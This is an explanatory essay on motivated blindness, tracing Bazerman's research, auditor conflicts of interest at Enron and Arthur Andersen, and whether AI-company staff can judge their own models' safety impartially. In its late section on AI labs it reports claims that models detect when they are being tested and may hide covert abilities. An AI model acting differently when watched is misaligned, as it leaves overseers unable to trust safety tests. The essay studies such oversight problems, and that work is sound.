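# Motivated blindness and safety oversight inside commercial AI labs

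## What motivated blindness means and how it differs from fraud, fear and honest error

Motivated blindness is the failure to notice other people's unethical conduct because noticing it would harm one's own interests. People are usually unaware that they are doing this. Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, and several co-authors developed the idea in the 2000s, largely from the case of auditors, who check the books of the companies that hire and pay them. They have since applied it to credit-rating agencies, baseball and car makers. AI companies raise a similar question because many of the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release work for the company that will earn money by releasing it.

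Bazerman and his co-authors have used "motivated blindness" in a narrow and a broad sense. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011), a Harvard Business Review article, uses both. The narrow sense is overlooking "the unethical behavior of others when it's in our interest to remain ignorant". The broad sense covers any unwelcome information, and *Ethics and Capitalism* (Anderson, 2011), a newspaper article from the same month, quotes the pair describing it as "the tendency to overlook information that works against one's best interest". An engineer who misses a weak fuel tank has missed a hazard, and perhaps nobody has done anything wrong. If the term includes such cases, it becomes hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to reach.

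Motivated blindness, in the narrow sense, requires four conditions. Somebody else must have acted wrongly. The signs must have been within the observer's reach. Seeing them must have threatened something the observer valued, such as a fee, a job or a friendship. And that threat must be the reason the observer missed them, so that the same person with the same evidence and nothing to lose would have been more likely to notice them. This causal condition matters most and is by far the hardest to check.

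Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's example of a hiring manager has all four. They write that the manager is less likely to notice a new employee's ethical infractions than colleagues who have no need to justify the hire, especially if the infractions help the employee's results. The manager may not see the behaviour at all. The manager may also see a hint of it and quickly explain it away, which is an important form of motivated blindness that is easy to forget.

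### Where the idea came from

The idea of motivated blindness grew out of a wider one, bounded ethicality, which Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005) used for the psychological limits that lead people to act against their own ethical standards without realising it. Their chapter, *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, extends Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", his account of how limited computing power limits human reasoning, to ethical judgment. It argues that the limits on ethical judgment are lopsided, in that people hold a stubborn view of themselves as moral, competent and deserving. These qualities would protect someone in a conflict of interest, where a person's interests or loyalties pull against the duty to judge impartially, so people who believe they have them see no conflict to guard against. In one set of studies that the chapter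 cites, about 85% of participants thought themselves more objective than their average peer.

Bounded ethicality, in that chapter, concerns one's own conduct. The three authors expressly did not dispute people's ability to spot conflicts of interest in the situations of others. The turn outward came in 2008 with "See No Evil", a chapter by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Bazerman about people who overlook somebody else's wrongdoing. It describes four tendencies:

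- People overlook unethical conduct when recognising it would harm them.
- They overlook it when standards slip slowly.
- They overlook it unless it is clear, immediate and direct.
- They judge it only after a bad outcome, and not while someone is making the decision.

Motivated blindness is the tendency that turns on harm to oneself. The others need no motive. In an experiment that *Ethical Breakdowns* describes, Bazerman and colleagues told some participants that a drug company had raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 a pill to $9. Others read that the company had sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then charged $15. Participants judged the company more harshly for the direct price rise, even though patients paid more in the other story. They had no stake in this fictional company, so self-interest cannot account for their leniency, and people who read both stories together reversed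 the verdict. (The evidence for slow slippage included an experiment that Bazerman no longer stands by.)

Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, of the University of Notre Dame, presented these ideas to managers in their 2011 book *Blind Spots*. In *On Behavioral Ethics*, an excerpt from the book, they argue that ethics training fails because it assumes that people recognise an ethical dilemma when they face one.

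In *The Power of Noticing* (2014), Bazerman gives an example from his own work as an expert witness for the US Department of Justice against the tobacco industry. Just before he was due to testify, he felt pressure from the government to water down his written testimony. He was busy and vaguely uneasy, and he did nothing. Only when he read six weeks later that another expert had reported similar pressure did he see the request as possible witness tampering. In the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss*, he says that the truth often lies "somewhere in the middle" between failing to notice and noticing but failing to act. Harvard Magazine (2014) quotes his description of that state of mind as "I just feel that something's wrong." This complicates the definition of motivated blindness, because someone who half notices a problem isn't fully blind to it, but isn't clearly choosing to keep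 quiet about it either.

### Failures that look the same from outside

When a scandal breaks, the people who stood near it and raised no alarm may have failed in quite different ways.

*Behavioral Ethics* (Bazerman and Gino, 2012) discusses the firms that sold their clients Bernard Madoff's fund, a multibillion-dollar fraud. The fund's reported returns beat the market year after year with little risk. Finance experts had argued that nobody could do this, and the US securities regulator had received repeated warnings. Bazerman and Gino write that some sellers may have been crooks, but they believe that many others never considered the ethics at all because they saw the matter as an investment decision. They don't estimate how many sellers were in each group. Evidence that a seller knew about the fraud would help separate the corrupt sellers from the others. It could be a private message, an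 altered record, or a seller's decision to keep his own family's savings out of the fund.

Wilful blindness is a legal doctrine that describes a different state of mind from motivated blindness. Under the test that the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a wilfully blind person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The telltale sign is such a step, as when an executive tells staff not to put their concerns in writing or declines to open a report. Someone with motivated blindness in the strict sense never formed the suspicion, so the doctrine does not cover them, though a negligence standard might.

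Plain inattention involves no interest in missing anything. Tuck School of Business' *Ethicist Max Bazerman Explains Blind Spots* describes a classroom demonstration in which Bazerman asks students to count the passes in a 30-second film of basketball players. A woman with an umbrella walks through the game, and he says that only about 5% of first-time viewers see her. Nobody gains by missing her, and viewers say they were busy watching for something else. Inattention can be distinguished from motivated blindness by which things a person misses. A distracted accountant should overlook errors that make the client look better about as often as errors that make it look worse. If the missed errors mostly make the client look better, distraction is a poor explanation.

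Fear differs from motivated blindness because frightened people notice the problem but keep quiet. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's leading example of motivated blindness, the Ford Pinto, may partly be a case of fear. The Pinto was a compact car of the 1970s that tended to leak fuel and catch fire in rear-end collisions, and more than two dozen people died or suffered injuries before Ford recalled it. Engineers had found the danger in crash tests before production. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel attribute motivated blindness to the senior executives, but they also quote a company official, from a 1977 magazine article, on whether anyone had told the executive Lee Iacocca about the flaw. "Hell no," the official said, explaining that the person "would have been fired". If that is right, people below Iacocca saw the problem and kept quiet, and he may never have been given the evidence. One way to tell fear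 from blindness is to remove the fear. Frightened witnesses can describe what they saw once they have a promise of anonymity or a job elsewhere, but people who never noticed the problem have nothing to report. Whistleblower protection therefore does little about motivated blindness, although it helps people who are afraid to speak.

Motivated blindness also differs from honest disagreement. Ford ran a formal cost-benefit analysis that put dollar amounts on lives, and found that lawsuits would be cheaper than a repair. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives thought this unethical. A manager who can accurately state the objection to such a calculation but rejects it has noticed the issue and disagrees. Disagreement is the better explanation if people with nothing to gain are split in the same way, but there is reason to suspect something more than disagreement if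 opinions line up with who profits from them.

### A hard case: the signing-first paper

Bazerman has since given a much better documented example, which also involves him. In 2012 he, Gino, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely of Duke University published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It reported that people fill in forms more truthfully if they sign a promise of honesty at the top rather than at the bottom. Two of the three experiments took place in a laboratory. The third used data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer, and those who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

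The laboratory paper had been hard to publish before the insurance experiment was added, according to a City Journal review of Bazerman's later book. While he and his co-authors were writing the combined version, Bazerman thought it odd that customers had driven an average of 24,000 miles in a year, when 13,000 to 15,000 is typical. A co-author eventually explained that the readings might span more than twelve months, and Bazerman accepted this. By his own account, the published paper brought him and other co-authors consulting work and new research opportunities.

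In August 2021 three behavioural scientists and a group of anonymous researchers published evidence on the scientists' blog, Data Colada, that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The miles driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none above that, as if a random number generator had produced them, and customers had apparently never rounded a reading. The bloggers wrote that the data could not show who did it. Because Ariely was the only author in touch with the insurer, they thought it could have been him, someone in his laboratory or someone at the company. According to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, Ariely replied that the company had collected, entered and merged the data, and that he had not suspected problems or tested for irregularities. The insurer says that it supplied a much smaller data set, and that the study's file seemed to mix real numbers with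 "synthesized or fabricated" ones.

In a later blog post about one of the laboratory experiments, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) found eight rows that were duplicates or out of sequence, all extreme in the direction the hypothesis predicted. They also found traces in the file suggesting that somebody had moved rows between conditions by hand. They write that a different person tampered with these data, and that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing them. They also write that none of Ariely's co-authors faked the insurance data. City Journal reports that Harvard's investigators judged it more likely than not that Gino had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The university revoked her tenure in 2025.

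Gino denies the allegations. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, on her website Francesca v. Harvard, she objects that the bloggers analysed only one of three outcome measures and misrepresented an Excel feature. Their post does report a second measure, on which the suspect rows also show the effect. She sued Harvard, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she has asked the judge to reconsider one of them, a breach of contract claim.

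No evidence links Bazerman to any tampering, and he had little chance of noticing the signs of it in the laboratory data, which were a handful of misplaced rows in a spreadsheet that a colleague had handled. He could have noticed the signs in the insurance data. He had already seen the strange average, and a simple chart of the mileages would have shown the rest. In *Inside an Academic Scandal*, Bazerman (2025) concedes that he had the skills to detect the fraud and calls himself complicit, but maintains that he did not overlook it intentionally and "had no suspicions". He also clearly had something to lose.

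It is much less clear whether that stake explains the lapse. Bazerman calls it "bounded awareness", a term for predictable failures to notice available information, whether or not anyone gains by them. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal*, a commentary from the University of Texas, attributes his part in it to too much trust. His conduct gives this some support. He asked about the mileage, his own follow-up experiments undermined the finding, and when he leaned towards retraction in 2020, he lost a vote among his co-authors. In July 2021 he, Shu and Gino requested a retraction, according to a statement quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The journal retracted the paper that year. He told the Boston broadcaster GBH that he was probably guilty of the same failure of oversight "on a hundred other papers as well". That habit cannot settle the question, because although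 such a general habit suggests trust, he was also an author of those papers and stood to gain from each of them.

Other details point towards motive. Bazerman allows in his book that co-authors may accept unlikely explanations because they want to believe an appealing result, and this fits the mileage episode well. Data Colada reports another anomaly. The file Ariely emailed to Mazar in February 2011 showed the effect running in the wrong direction. When she asked about it, he wrote that he had switched the condition labels by mistake while renaming them, and she switched them back. Nobody can now say whether the authors would have accepted an explanation that turned a good result into a bad one.

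The closest available comparison is with the team that re-examined the work in 2020, which included people who had not worked on the original paper. One of these newcomers looked at the old insurance data and found that the two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Perhaps a fresh eye helped, though the failed replications had also given everyone a reason to look. But the whole team, newcomers included, then suggested in print that the random assignment had failed, and it was outsiders who recognised the fabrication. Bazerman clearly misplaced his trust, and motivated blindness is a plausible but unproven explanation.

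Nearly everyone close to a scandal had something to lose from its discovery, so a critic who already knows the facts can call almost any lapse motivated. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel do this in Mendoza College of Business' *Ethical Blind Spots*. Warren Buffett failed to intervene when his executive David Sokol told him that he owned shares in Lubrizol, a company that Buffett's firm later bought. They write that Buffett probably did not consciously ignore the warning signs and "didn't see them at all". They may be right, but we can't tell whether he would have seen the signs if he had been indifferent to Sokol and the deal.

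Testing for motivated blindness requires people with different interests to look at the same evidence. Kronzon and Darley came close in a 1999 experiment that Chugh and colleagues describe. They showed participants a videotaped negotiation containing an ethically questionable deception, and randomly allied some with the victim and some with the perpetrator. The victim's allies found the deception more reprehensible than either the perpetrator's allies or neutral observers did. Because sides were assigned at random, the side itself must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured how harshly people judged a deception they had been shown, not whether they would have noticed it. Chugh and colleagues also report no gap between the perpetrator's allies and the neutral observers, though motivated blindness would predict one.

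## Why auditors paid by their clients miss problems, and how good the evidence is

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to hire outside auditors, but investors and lenders are the people who most need an honest result. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that auditors become biased while they are still forming an opinion, rather than forming an accurate opinion and then reporting a more favorable one, as is usually assumed. They also argued that auditors very rarely collude with clients deliberately. If they are right, threats and appeals to conscience will do little, because auditors believe what they sign.

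Their article opens with Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years. Investors who sued pointed out that the partner in charge had lost extra profit-sharing in 1988 for selling too few of the firm's services. The next year he began selling them to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. The example is awkward, since the jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable on fraud charges.

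The article's main evidence comes from experiments in which participants took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same file and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially larger awards than defendants did. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor having them write an essay for the other side measurably changed the gap. People who learned about the bias expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. The gap shrank a great deal when participants learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that taking a side changes how people read the evidence.

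Bazerman and colleagues think auditors face stronger pressures than these participants did. An auditor knows the managers whom a negative report would hurt, but not the investors whom a lenient one would hurt. The auditor can lose a client immediately over a negative report, while any penalty for leniency comes later, if at all. Accounting rules also leave room for interpretation. These are sensible reasons to expect bias, but "impossibility" is too strong. The experiments found an average difference between two groups of people who weren't auditors, and some individuals may well have judged fairly. The journal labelled the article "Opinion".

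### How the arrangement could slant an audit

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) developed the argument into a theory of "moral seduction", in which pressures gradually build up and slant professionals' conclusions without their noticing. The paper traces the pressures on auditors to three features of the job.

Managers can hire and fire the auditor. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one. Some audit firms also bid below cost for a new client's audit, hoping to earn the money back later, so they need to keep the client for years. There is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire lowers the quality of audits.

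Auditors also take jobs with the companies they audit. Those who hope for such a job have a reason to please the client, and those whose former colleagues now work there may come to see the two firms as one group. Several older studies cited in the article found that audits got worse the longer the auditor and client had worked together.

Finally, audit firms sell their clients other services, such as consulting and tax advice. By 1999 these services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. An unfavourable opinion could therefore cost a firm much more than the audit fee.

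Selective perception may be one reason honest auditors miss problems. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's idea that people ask "Can I believe it?" of welcome claims and "Must I believe it?" of unwelcome ones. They argue that self-interest works quickly and without effort, whereas professional duty takes deliberate thought, so self-interest often prevails. Much of their support is by analogy. For example, they cite an experiment, quite unlike an audit, in which people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising two digits.

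Auditors also review accounts that someone else prepared. In a 1997 study by Kristina Diekmann and colleagues, people were more cautious about favouring themselves when making a proposal than when only approving one. An auditor may likewise approve an aggressive figure that they would never have proposed.

Moore and colleagues think small concessions then grow from year to year. Suppose an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was a mistake. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, auditor and client are covering up the violations together. This is plausible, but it ends in knowing fraud, so motivated blindness could describe only the early stages. The psychological evidence behind it is also weaker than it once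 seemed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for the classic 1976 experiment on why people persist with a failing decision.

The last mechanism is accountability, which can make matters worse. People who must justify themselves to an audience tend to drift towards what they know it wants and find reasons for doing so, and auditors know what their clients' managers want to hear. People think more self-critically when they respect the audience and can't guess its views.

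A theory of unconscious bias is hard to test against real scandals. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, the industry's lobbyists said there was no evidence that consulting work had compromised a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that no single case of lung cancer can be attributed to smoking either, and that people who don't know they are biased don't write incriminating memos. This is fair, but it also means that the absence of such memos isn't evidence for the theory.

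### Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company, hid losses and debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. In November 2001 it brought two of them, Chewco and JEDI, back into its accounts. According to a filing by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, this removed $405 million of profit over four years and raised the debt reported for each year by between $561 million and $711 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

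Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was subject to all three pressures. Enron chose and paid the firm, and staff moved between the two. Andersen was also auditing transactions on which it had advised. It had earned $5.7 million from work that included advice on how to account for the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), an article on Enron's internal investigation. Andersen's founder had once told a client that he would not approve its misleading accounts for all the money in Chicago. Moore and Loewenstein write that shortly before Enron collapsed, the firm was preparing to advertise an "integrated audit" with Enron as the example.

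But some people at Andersen did notice. Carl Bass belonged to the firm's Professional Standards Group, which advised its auditors on difficult accounting questions. He had been objecting to Enron's practices since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Enron executives complained about him, and Andersen reassigned him in 2001.

Fox News' *Andersen partner Duncan pushed the rules* reports testimony from Andersen's later trial about one case in which the audit team received such advice. Enron wanted to use the stronger of its "Raptor" entities to cover the losses of two failing ones. Bass and a colleague concluded that Enron would still have to report the entities separately, but the team under David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, disregarded them. Moore and colleagues, citing a newspaper investigation, say instead that the firm's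 top leaders decided to overrule the group.

The standards group, which did not depend on Enron's goodwill as Duncan's team did, looked at the same transactions and saw the problem. That fits motivated blindness, but the two groups may also have differed in temperament, because nobody assigned people to them at random and a standards group is likely to attract sticklers. Bass said that Enron had already had him taken off one of its audits in 1999 for being "too rule-oriented".

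A bigger difficulty is that Duncan's team had heard the objections, so it can't have been blind to them. It may have convinced itself that they were wrong, which would be motivated reasoning, or it may have known that they were right. Duncan was able to spot a misleading statement. In October 2001 he warned Enron that wording in a news release "could be misconstrued or misunderstood by investors", according to a memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*, though by then Enron was about to disclose its troubles anyway. The case shows clearly that a firm can override its own watchdogs when a client is valuable, but it is weak evidence that auditors fail to see problems.

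### Experiments with auditors and hired advisers

In the first of three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined working for a potential investor in the company. Those in the role of the company's auditor approved its accounts in 29% of cases, against 21% for those in the investor's role (p = .037; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Years of experience made no difference.

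The effect is small, at less than half an extra approval per auditor over five cases. The authors think the setting may have understated it, because nobody had to face a client and the participants were on their guard. They had all recently joined from Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, there was no neutral group for comparison. Perhaps the auditors working for the company judged normally, while those working for the investor were stricter because an investor would want caution.

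The experiment also did not support the idea that approving someone else's figures is especially risky. Half the auditors worked out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version, and this had no significant effect on whether they approved it.

The result for a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, contains a misprint. The paper gives an F (a ratio that compares differences between groups with variation within them) of 4.07 and a p of .081, and describes the result as not significant. But an F of 4.07 would give a p of about .046, below the usual cut-off of .05. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the printed averages and spreads imply an F of about 3.4 and a p of about .07. So the F is probably the misprint, and the result is not significant, as reported. The approval figures pass the same check.

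Experiment 2 used 112 paid volunteers, with an average age of 24, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All read the same material about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate fell within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

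The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some relied on the client to reward them afterwards. Pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. This fits poorly with the 1997 article's claim that bias grows with self-interest, but it isn't strong evidence that pay doesn't bias judgment. The 56 agents were spread over six combinations of role and pay, with only nine or ten in each, and they had only a few dollars at stake, while an auditor's career can be at stake.

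Agents admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the experts' figure. (The paper gives this gap as $2.9 million, which does not match its own averages.) Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Agents could also bet on their accuracy, and those who were closer to the experts were no more likely to bet.

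Experiment 3 used another 112 volunteers and paid every agent a flat $9. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' agents again gave higher private values than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness to the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for agents who did. That gap could easily be chance (p = .11), but the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real effect.

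The effect of role is convincing within these two experiments because it is large and appeared twice. Its cause is less clear. Agents had seen their client's figure and given one-sided advice before making their private estimates, and people tend to stay close to numbers and arguments that are fresh in their minds, even without a motive. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the client's figure, but that adjustment does not remove the influence of the agents' own advice. None of the three experiments contained misconduct for participants to notice. They measured how people value things when the right answer is uncertain, so they are much stronger evidence that auditors' judgment favours clients than that auditors overlook fraud.

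### A finding that did not replicate

A separate set of experiments did study people who were meant to catch cheating. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one time in ten, and participants then lost $5 if they had approved a bad estimate.

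For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other half, they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the final six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the sudden jump. In a follow-up, 74 people went through the same process and then made their own estimates, for which they were paid according to accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for the others, so the gradual rise may have partly changed what they believed. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate gained a participant only about six cents on average, so greed would be a poor explanation for the approvals.

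Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers Gino co-wrote. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original result. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

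Many honest findings fail to replicate, so a failed replication is not evidence of misconduct. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and only about half the papers replicated. The 2010 experiments on auditors and agents date from the same period, so they deserve some caution too.

The failure matters for auditing because the year-by-year story of Andersen and its clients depends on watchdogs getting used to slow decline. Four studies described in PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) found that people were more likely to bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it by steps, though those studies concern people's own conduct and not what they notice in others. Another of the tendencies in "See No Evil", judging conduct by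 how it turns out, has also lost some support. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025), Li, Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, could not reproduce an experiment in which chance outcomes had changed how ethical a decision seemed.

### Reputation, liability and the accounting critics

Accounting researchers have long had a more hopeful account, in which auditors choose whether to be lenient and usually have good reason not to be. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large audit firms should resist pressure best, because a scandal over one client would put the fees from all the others at risk. Auditors can also be sued for damages. If this account is right, the risk to the rest of the firm's business outweighs the incentive to please one client.

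Moore and colleagues argue that an audit firm's interests differ from those of the partner who runs the account, whose career may depend on one client. They cite two studies from the 1980s that found no effect of firm size, but call the research inconclusive. They also note that a 1995 law, which the accounting industry supported, weakened the threat of lawsuits by limiting auditors' liability to their own share of the damages. Andersen collapsed even though it had a great reputation to lose, but one collapse is poor evidence about auditors in general, and most audits don't end in scandal.

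Researchers also dispute the effect of consulting fees. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that high fees for non-audit services were associated with signs of biased audits, but several later studies challenged such findings. Fee data can't easily settle the question, because companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their accounts.

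The timing of the scandals also supports the critics. US companies corrected their published earnings about 28 times a year between 1977 and 1997 and about 160 times a year between 1998 and 2002, according to figures that Moore and Loewenstein cite. Unconscious bias may well have been present throughout, but human psychology did not change in the late 1990s, so something else must explain the rise, such as executives' share options, fiercer competition for clients or weaker liability.

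In 2011, Karim Jamal and Shyam Sunder argued that good audits need not depend on mandated independence. They studied the market for baseball cards, where private graders certify the condition of cards and no law requires the graders to be independent. The example is a useful challenge to the view that conflicts of interest always ruin judgment. But a buyer who doubts a grade can send the card to a rival grader, whereas an investor who doubted Enron's accounts could not order a second audit. A better test would compare ordinary audits with audits by people whom the company neither chooses nor pays directly. Researchers later made this comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, although they also added random checks of those auditors' readings.

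## Does the concept describe engineers, evaluators and safety staff at AI companies?

Bazerman does not appear to have applied "motivated blindness" to AI companies. Others have, usually while discussing bias more broadly. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang discuss how biases could mislead AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They review earlier research and suggest experiments, but they did not test anyone who works at an AI company.

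By analogy with auditors, the argument about AI staff runs as follows:

1. Staff lose money, standing or the chance to pursue their mission if they judge a model too dangerous.
2. The evidence about danger is ambiguous.
3. Staff answer to people whose wishes they know.
4. The resulting bias is largely unconscious, so integrity does not remove it.

Therefore, a company's own judgments of risk lean towards "safe enough".

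The conclusion that judgments will be lenient doesn't quite follow from a pressure towards leniency, because opposing pressures may be as strong. The threat of lawsuits and reputational damage may restrain auditors. AI companies have a further restraint, because some of their staff took the job out of fear of the technology.

### What staff stand to lose

An engineer who reports a serious flaw may set back months of the team's work. A risk evaluator is anyone inside the company whose judgment informs the decision to train, use or release a model. An evaluator who calls a model too dangerous may cost colleagues money, because AI companies often pay staff partly in company shares. Leaders tend to hold the most shares and have the most say over release.

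Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, wrote publicly about his conflict of interest when he joined the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that employees with influence over trade-offs between safety and commercial success will lose money if they choose safety, and perhaps a lot if they choose to drop out of the AI race. Owning shares can distort what such an employee believes, for instance about the results of a safety test. It can also lead someone who sees the facts clearly to prefer what benefits shareholders, which is neither motivated blindness nor motivated reasoning. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more. His reasons included the chance to donate the money and his own security and freedom.

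Carlsmith recognized his conflict of interest, unlike people who think they are too objective to have one. But someone can know they have a conflict without knowing which of their judgments it has distorted.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave them up. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop*. Shares clearly don't blind everyone, since he became worried while he still expected to receive his. But his case is weak evidence about the people who stay. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and that he feared pressure to race would lead to cut corners later. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, though a warning about the whole industry would hardly raise their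 value.

Shares may not be the main problem. In the 2010 experiments, hired advisers' estimates depended heavily on which side they worked for, while their pay scheme made no detectable difference. Carlsmith also notes that someone on a cash salary may not want to risk it by causing trouble.

A company's mission could also contribute to motivated blindness. People who believe that their company is more careful than its rivals have an unselfish reason to hope that its next model is safe enough to release, and this motive may well be strongest in conscientious people. Coxon described what can feel like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

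### How much room the evidence leaves for bias

Bias can influence a judgement most when honest people could read the same evidence differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent August to October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

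Safety tests are hard to interpret for another reason. Coxon told Axios that models detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger covert abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

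Risk evaluators and leaders regularly have to make such forecasts. Engineers more often face questions with definite answers, such as whether a safety filter is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic itself disclosed. Anyone who checked would have found the filters off, so if bias played any part, it probably affected what people chose to check.

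### Whose approval they need

Just as an auditor knows that the client wants a clean report, engineers on a product team know that their manager wants to launch on time, and leaders know that investors want growth. Risk evaluators get more mixed signals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down, and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. An evaluator at Anthropic might expect credit for a worrying result, but a chief executive can want the whole industry to slow down and still want his own next model out on time.

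It is harder to test whether any resulting bias is unconscious. The advisers in the 2010 experiments greatly underestimated how far their role had shifted their estimates, but no comparable experiment on AI staff seems to exist. The 2010 experiments didn't measure integrity, so the claim that integrity is no protection is an inference. The conclusion about leniency could hold even if the bias is conscious, because knowingly lenient staff would skew results in the same direction. Whether people are aware of the bias matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

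### Worried staff, shared danger and open dissent

Companies often hire people for safety work because those people worry about AI, and that worry may bias them towards finding danger. Some evidence suggests that insiders can overestimate a warning sign. Anthropic staff had reported that a model called Mythos made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the speed-up at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. But a high figure alarms risk evaluators and also makes the company's product look good, so staff could have overestimated out of pride as easily as out of worry.

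People who fear AI in general can still be lenient towards their own company's model. An evaluator may think that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and still give this year's release the benefit of the doubt, especially if a less careful rival is about to release something similar.

AI staff also share the danger. Many AI researchers think a catastrophe could kill them and their families, whereas an auditor who misses a fraud doesn't expect to die of it. This should make AI staff more careful, but it may not make them careful enough. The harm to someone who objects is immediate and personal, while the catastrophe is uncertain and one person's objection may do little to prevent it.

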